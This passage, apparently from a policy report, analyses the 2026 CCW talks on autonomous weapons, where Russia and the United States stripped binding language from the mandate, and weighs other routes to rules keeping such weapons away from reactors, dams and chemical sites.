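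The Russian argument is partly right. A commander who followed Articles 56 and 57 conscientiously would choose the smaller circle in the radar example without a new treaty. But existing law leaves the size of the circle to the commander's judgement, which a rival cannot check in advance. The ICRC says that the proposed limits match what armies already do with such weapons. If so, Russia and the United States would give up little by accepting them, though the limits would also change less on the battlefield than campaigners hope.

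Russia disrupted the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The majority then gave up its wording piece by piece. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the text through the last night, as it changed from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of Russia's motives relies on corridor talk, but other reports agree on the result.

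The parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only at the end whether it is binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate commits the parties to writing a text, not just to more discussion. But it no longer commits them to including any restrictions, such as limits on area and target.

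### Faster routes to a binding rule

A state that wants a binding rule on reactors, dams and chemical works cannot expect one from the CCW before the end of 2028. It can use the two years to propose a clause that keeps the search areas of autonomous weapons a set distance from listed sites. The United States rejects Article 56 and would probably oppose a clause that copied it. The narrower search-area clause might do better, because it would still let commanders attack such a site if a person chose the target. But any protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

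The UN General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a conference. In 2025, 156 states voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but the resolution did not launch negotiations, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots (2025). Russia has said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as they did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty, and they would probably not sign one on dangerous installations.

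An agreement between two rivals could protect more than any of these, but both would have to sign it. Article 56 urges warring parties to conclude further agreements, and India and Pakistan have shown that exchanging coordinates can work. Such an agreement can cover every kind of weapon, including artillery, and the two governments can add ammonia tanks or power lines.

A government can bind itself without waiting for an enemy or a conference to agree. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding, although no other state had promised anything in return. A government could similarly declare that none of its weapons will search for targets within ten kilometres of a reactor, a large dam or a listed chemical tank. It would have to word the declaration as a legal commitment and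 could make it conditional on the enemy doing the same.
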